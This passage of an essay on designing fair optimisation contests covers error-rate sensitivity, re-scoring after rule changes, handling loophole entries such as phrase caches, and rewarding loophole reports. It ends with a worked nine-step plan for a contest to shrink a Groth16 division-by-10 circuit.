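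Smaller gains may disappear when errors accumulate over many additions. Suppose a change reduces the work per addition by 0.5% but raises the error rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. For a single addition, the work per success still falls by about 0.46%. Over 28 additions, the estimated success rate drops from 95.8% to 94.7%, and the work per successful attack rises by about 0.7%. Long and colleagues found stretches of the contest where apparent gains shrank or reversed this way. They treat the calculation as a sensitivity test, not a forecast for a real attack.

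### Changing the rules partway through

An audit or a complaint may show during a contest that the rules need to change. If the scorer has a simple fault, the organizer should correct it and re-score everyone. *Issues with three cases in validation set fixed* (LindaSt, 2024) announced a plan to re-evaluate every submission to a medical-imaging contest after an entrant reported three faulty test cases. Few people will object to re-scoring like this, especially since the organizers expected everyone's results to improve.

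Changing the scoring formula fairly is harder. Suppose a circuit contest first scores entries by the sum of their constraints and allocations, then decides to count each constraint six times.

| Entry | Constraints | Allocations | Season 1: plain sum | Season 2: constraints × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140 | 240 | 740 |
| B | 110 | 120 | 230 | 780 |

B wins under the old formula and A under the new one. The fairest solution is to let B keep the season 1 record and make A the entry to beat in season 2. The organizer should publish each score with the version of the rules that produced it, and also has to keep the old scorer. ECDSA.Fail's researchers did this for its frontier by linking each circuit to a saved copy of the repository, which includes the evaluator and the software versions it needs.

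Entrants should know in advance which version of the cost meter the final evaluation will use. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a forum thread about a contest that measures an entry's cost by its arithmetic operations, a participant asked whether the final evaluation would use the same meter as the public leaderboard or one with reported errors in the cost calculation fixed. Without an answer, a team can't tell which of its entries to nominate.

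Organizers should also reward people who report loopholes. An entrant who finds one can use it to set a record or report it and help everyone else. leon2k2k2k filed a report that undermined their own entry, and few people will do that without a reward. A contest that pays for records could pay about as much for the first useful report of a serious loophole, and let the reporter's best valid entry stand. The reward shouldn't depend on whether the reporter had used the loophole, because otherwise the people who know most about it will keep quiet.

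### Should an entry that followed the rules lose its place?

Maio called the organizers' decision in March to ban phrase caches retroactively a "rug pull". Entrants had spent time and money on the technique, and Maio read the rules as placing no restrictions on evaluation methods. RoyiRa's entry included a table showing that it met the limits on training time, evaluation time and file size. OpenAI's *Model Craft Parameter Golf Challenge Terms and Conditions* also requires entries to meet limits on size and computing time. If an organizer can reject entries that meet the published limits, entrants have to guess what the organizer will dislike, and cautious people may avoid good but unusual ideas.

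Inconsistent decisions make this worse. codemath3000 argued for entry 2135 partly by citing an earlier record whose missing logs arrived after another entry had beaten it. People will look for precedents once an organizer starts making exceptions.

But leaving a bad entry in place is unfair to people who understood the contest's purpose and chose not to exploit the metric. It also misleads everyone who uses the leaderboard, and in a contest with many AI agents, the next hundred entries may copy it. And organizers can't list every forbidden trick in advance.

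The most useful distinction seems to be whether the published number is true. The 0.1003 bits per byte reported by a phrase cache with invalid probabilities doesn't measure prediction. A program that has already learned from the test text hasn't achieved its score on unseen text. The organizer can remove such entries without inventing a rule, but it should explain the decision and make it quickly. Maio had spent about $80 on computing for tuned entries whose legality was still uncertain.

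ECDSA.Fail's searches for favorable inputs are different because the circuits had the qubit counts in the table and passed the test that the rules prescribed. Removing them afterwards would punish people for a weakness in the test. It is better to keep the records, publish each circuit's error rate next to its score, and change the test for the next season. An organizer that has promised a prize should still pay it, even if it no longer wants to advertise the result.

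Some cases will remain doubtful, so the rules should state who decides them and how long they have. The rules should also state that rule changes apply only to later entries, though false scores on earlier entries can still be corrected.

### A worked plan for a small contest

Suppose a payments company proves thousands of divisions by 10 in each of its Groth16 proofs and wants a faster circuit for them. Each division takes a number a below 65,536 and returns the quotient q and remainder r.

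1. Define the purpose. The intended cost is the time to produce one of the company's proofs on its own server. The organizer writes this down with the current figure, so that nobody can reinterpret the goal after seeing the winner.

2. Specify a valid entry. In ordinary whole numbers, q is a/10 rounded down and r is what remains. The only assumption is that a is below 65,536, which the company's existing circuit checks. Entrants must prove soundness and completeness in Lean. The organizer proves that each a has only one correct answer, then confirms that the judge rejects the impossible circuit, the empty one and the zero-cost one that divides in the field.

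3. Publish a dull starting circuit. It builds q from 13 bits and r from four bits, b₀ to b₃. It forces each bit to be 0 or 1 and adds two constraints:

```
(10q + r) · 1 = a
b₃ · (b₁ + b₂) = 0
```

The last constraint keeps r below 10, because r can be 8 or more only if b₁ and b₂ are both 0. The circuit has 17 allocations, 19 constraints and 73 nonzero matrix entries.

4. Set the weights by timing test circuits on the server. If the results match the earlier invented measurements, a constraint counts as 6, an allocation as 1 and a nonzero entry as 0.005. The starting circuit then scores 131.4. An entrant can compute b₀ from a and the other bits, which removes one allocation and one constraint but adds 13 nonzero entries. That lowers the score to 124.4.

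5. Test what the proofs don't cover. The organizer runs each entry's witness recipe on all 65,536 inputs and rejects any recipe that takes more than twice as long as the starting circuit's. No sampling is necessary.

6. Protect the scorer. Entrants prove their counts as well as their circuits, and comparator checks everything on a fresh machine with fixed versions of Lean and its libraries. The organizer publishes the scoring code and checks the counts for three small circuits by hand.

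7. Run a four-week season. The judge posts valid entries immediately but marks new records as provisional until a person has read them, within two days. An entry counts from the moment the judge accepts its final files. The first person to report a serious loophole earns the same prize as a record. If the formula needs to change, the new version starts next season.

8. Audit the result. After the season closes, the organizer times the starting circuit, every tenth record, the largest jumps and the winner. Each test proves 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 divisions, because padding could hide or exaggerate a gain at any one size. It repeats each timing at least 30 times, since individual runs vary by a few percent. Someone also reads the code changes and classifies them.

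9. Install the winner in the company's real circuit and time whole proofs. If the winner scored 124.4, the formula predicts a 5.3% saving on the divisions. If the measured saving is less than half of that, the organizer publishes the shortfall beside the record and measures the weights again before season 2.
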